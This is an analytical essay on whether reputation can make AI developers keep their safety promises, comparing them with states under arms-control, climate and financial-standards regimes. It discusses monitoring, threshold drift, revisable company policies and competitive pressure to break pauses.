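AI differs from arms control, climate and finance in six ways that could affect how well reputation works. Reputation is weaker because home governments can punish developers for restraint, breaches are hard to see, companies can rewrite their promises, and a careful developer may lose its lead. Having companies make the promises mostly strengthens reputation, because courts and regulators can act against a company. There are only a few leading developers, which makes them easier to watch but harder to punish.

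Whether a company can have an international reputation of its own depends partly on how independent it is. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer summarised his 2021 argument that a few technology companies had gained enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes him as writing that these companies "maintain foreign relations and answer to constituencies".

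Bremmer's best example came the next year, when Elon Musk's satellite company kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian naval forces. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer says even the Pentagon couldn't change Musk's mind.

Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, thinks states will prevail over big technology companies. In a passage reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he notes that the Chinese company Huawei lost its supply of chips because a government blocked the sales. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, also thinks that governments have the final say. Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU over its rules, but he withdrew the threat within days. She concludes that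 OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market. But she adds that governments are often unwilling to use their power. American technology companies have avoided binding federal rules partly by presenting themselves as indispensable in the race with China.

Bremmer's position is now closer to theirs than it was in the 2021 essay. He now says that companies both shape the American state and depend on it, while in China the state controls the companies.

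Events in 2026 mostly support Walt and Bradford. The US government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in an afternoon, and Anthropic couldn't stop it. But Musk had the power to withhold service in Ukraine, and OpenAI was free to withdraw from Europe. The strictest safety promises are also promises to withhold something, in this case a model, so companies are fairly independent in the area that matters most here. Anthropic kept its limits on military use after the Pentagon punished it, so a foreign government could learn something from that about Anthropic, not just about the United States.

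A company is also easier to punish than a state, because regulators can fine it or close a market to it, and customers can sue it. But companies can disappear in ways that large states rarely do. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia negotiated the next nuclear agreements. Inflection AI signed the Seoul pledge when Microsoft had already hired most of its staff, and nobody has had much reason since then to ask where its framework is. For a company as large as Google, exposure to legal penalties should matter more than the risk of disappearing.

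### A home government that punishes restraint

Unlike a state that signs a treaty, an AI developer answers to a government that can punish it for keeping its commitments. The developer needs that government's permission to export and often wants government contracts. Bremmer argues that advanced technologies now need so much state support that staying close to Washington is a strategic necessity. If so, a developer will struggle to keep a promise that Washington dislikes.

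Domestic politics can make states break their promises too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after President George W. Bush said it hindered the development of defences against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Its position on the Paris Agreement has changed with its presidents. A foreign government that relies on an American promise always runs the risk that an election will undo it, whoever makes the promise.

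But the leaders who withdrew from those treaties could have chosen to stay, whereas a chief executive may be unable to keep a promise even if they want to. FATF avoids much of this problem because it judges governments on laws and agencies they control.

A company's restraint is more convincing when it continues despite pressure at home. That makes international reputation matter more only if foreign customers can still reward the company, and its government may be able to prevent that with export controls. On balance, this difference makes reputation matter less, although the effect is smaller when the home government is itself asking for caution, as the US government was by September 2026.

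### A handful of developers

In February 2021 FATF had 19 countries on its grey list. An investor who avoided all of them could still choose among well over a hundred others. But only a few companies supply the most capable AI models, so a customer who punishes one by avoiding it loses a large share of the available options.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best model is worth $130 million a year to a ministry, the next best is worth $110 million, and each costs $100 million. Switching to the second would lose the ministry $20 million a year, so it should switch only if it expects more than that in yearly harm from the first developer's broken promise. If the second model were worth $129 million, an expected harm of just over $1 million a year would be enough.

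The second case may often be closer to the truth. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A customer who rejected every American developer would therefore have to settle for roughly last year's capabilities, which are enough for many uses. However, customers might distrust Chinese developers more than American ones.

Having few developers also makes them easier to watch. New START had only two parties, so each could concentrate its satellites and inspectors on the other. Researchers can read every document that a dozen developers publish, which would be impractical with 10,000. Having few developers therefore strengthens reputation's influence as long as customers have an acceptable alternative, but weakens it when one company is far ahead.

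### Breaches that outsiders can't see

Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not a careless safety test. When evidence is poor, observers also risk punishing the wrong company.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 developers break a promise to test their models properly (these figures are invented too). If published documents look suspicious for 60% of the developers that break the promise and 20% of those that keep it, 6 guilty developers and 18 innocent ones will look suspicious. Three out of four suspicious-looking developers have done nothing wrong, so a sensible government would hesitate to punish any of them. If inspectors could catch 90% of the guilty and wrongly accuse only 1% of the innocent, they would identify 9 guilty developers and about 1 innocent one, and the government could act with much more confidence.

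*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international AI agreements published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain number of calculations. Training a large model takes many specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have a chance of detecting it. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ calculations to 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

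Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a warhead count, but a threshold based on it goes out of date. If better methods halve the calculations needed to train a model each year, one that takes 2 × 10²⁵ calculations today will take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years and fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest a review every couple of months.

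Counting calculations also doesn't show how carefully a developer behaved. Scholefield and colleagues therefore want an international network of AI safety institutes to audit each large model and its developer's security and management, with the authority to pause development. But tests of AI models are still immature, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that these tests can't currently certify a model as safe. An auditor can check that a developer ran the tests it promised, which helps in judging the developer's reputation but is much less help in judging how dangerous its model is.

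The use of embedded evaluators suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. METR's six staff at Anthropic can see far more than a New START inspector could. However, METR's staff are there by invitation, while the inspectors had a treaty right to see the number they needed to verify. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence in METR's separate November report.

Poor visibility probably weakens reputation's influence more than the other differences do, because nobody can reward or punish conduct they don't know about. It is also among the easiest to change, since governments could give evaluators a legal right to the access they need.

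### Promises that companies can rewrite

By July 2026 the four leading American developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and none of them needed anyone else's consent to do so. Under New START, by contrast, neither the United States nor Russia could raise its own warhead limit without the other's agreement.

Treaties can be flexible too. Either country could leave New START with three months' notice if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The members of the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly added chemicals to it, and FATF updates its standards. AI commitments also need room for revision, because AI changes so quickly that a fixed promise will soon become useless or harmful. But the members of the Montreal Protocol and FATF revise their rules together, which lets them make the rules stricter, while a developer that revises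 its own policy under competitive pressure has more reason to loosen it.

Finke looks at how states could leave a possible treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed but can't physically stop each other from cheating, so their main reason to comply is that cheating would damage their reputations. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue. None of the treaties he reviewed specifies when the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how one country can withdraw.

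Finke recommends that the limits start immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one.

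The plan has a weakness at the five-year point, when a country that wants the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke accepts some of this risk because he thinks countries are unlikely to join a treaty they can't leave. He also thinks developers that expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months before the expiry date preparing to speed up.

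Companies could adopt the notice period without waiting for a treaty. If a developer promised to announce any weakening of its safety policy four months before it took effect, customers and governments could object while the old policy still applied. California requires developers only to publish a change and the reasons for it within 30 days of making it. But a company could drop the notice period too, unless a contract or law held it to the promise. Reputation constrains developers less while they can rewrite their promises, because they can abandon a commitment without technically breaking it.

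### Restraint and the lead

Finke describes AI development as a race whose participants want to slow down, or claim to, but fear that rivals would overtake them. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

The United States and the Soviet Union were in a nuclear arms race, but both gave up a possible military advantage under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted 30 years. But a country gains very little from a small violation of a nuclear treaty. A country with 1,600 warheads is hardly more powerful than one with 1,550, which may be why Russia's possible excess in 2024 caused little alarm. A few months' lead in AI could matter much more, especially if the leader can use its models to build better ones.

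A country may also be able to pause without losing its lead when a single company can't. If the United States is about seven months ahead of China, all American developers could stop for four months and the country would still be about three months ahead. An individual American developer is rarely more than a few months ahead of the next one, so it could lose its whole lead by stopping alone for four months. This is an argument for rules that bind every developer in a country. It also means a company's refusal to pause alone is weak evidence that it doesn't care about its reputation.

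Fear of losing the lead doesn't excuse developers for breaking promises that take little time away from building models, such as publishing a framework, notifying the victims of a breach or giving an evaluator access. Reputation can therefore help get these promises kept, much as it does in other fields. A promise to stop training will probably need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which made it expensive for countries to stay outside the treaty.

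Finke raises a further problem with relying on reputation, which is most valuable to a country that expects to keep trading with others. He is uncertain whether countries with advanced AI will still gain much from trading with those without it. The same doubt applies to companies. A developer that needs foreign customers, chips and researchers has reason to care about its reputation abroad. If its models became so capable that it needed these much less, it would have less reason to keep its promises to people in other countries.
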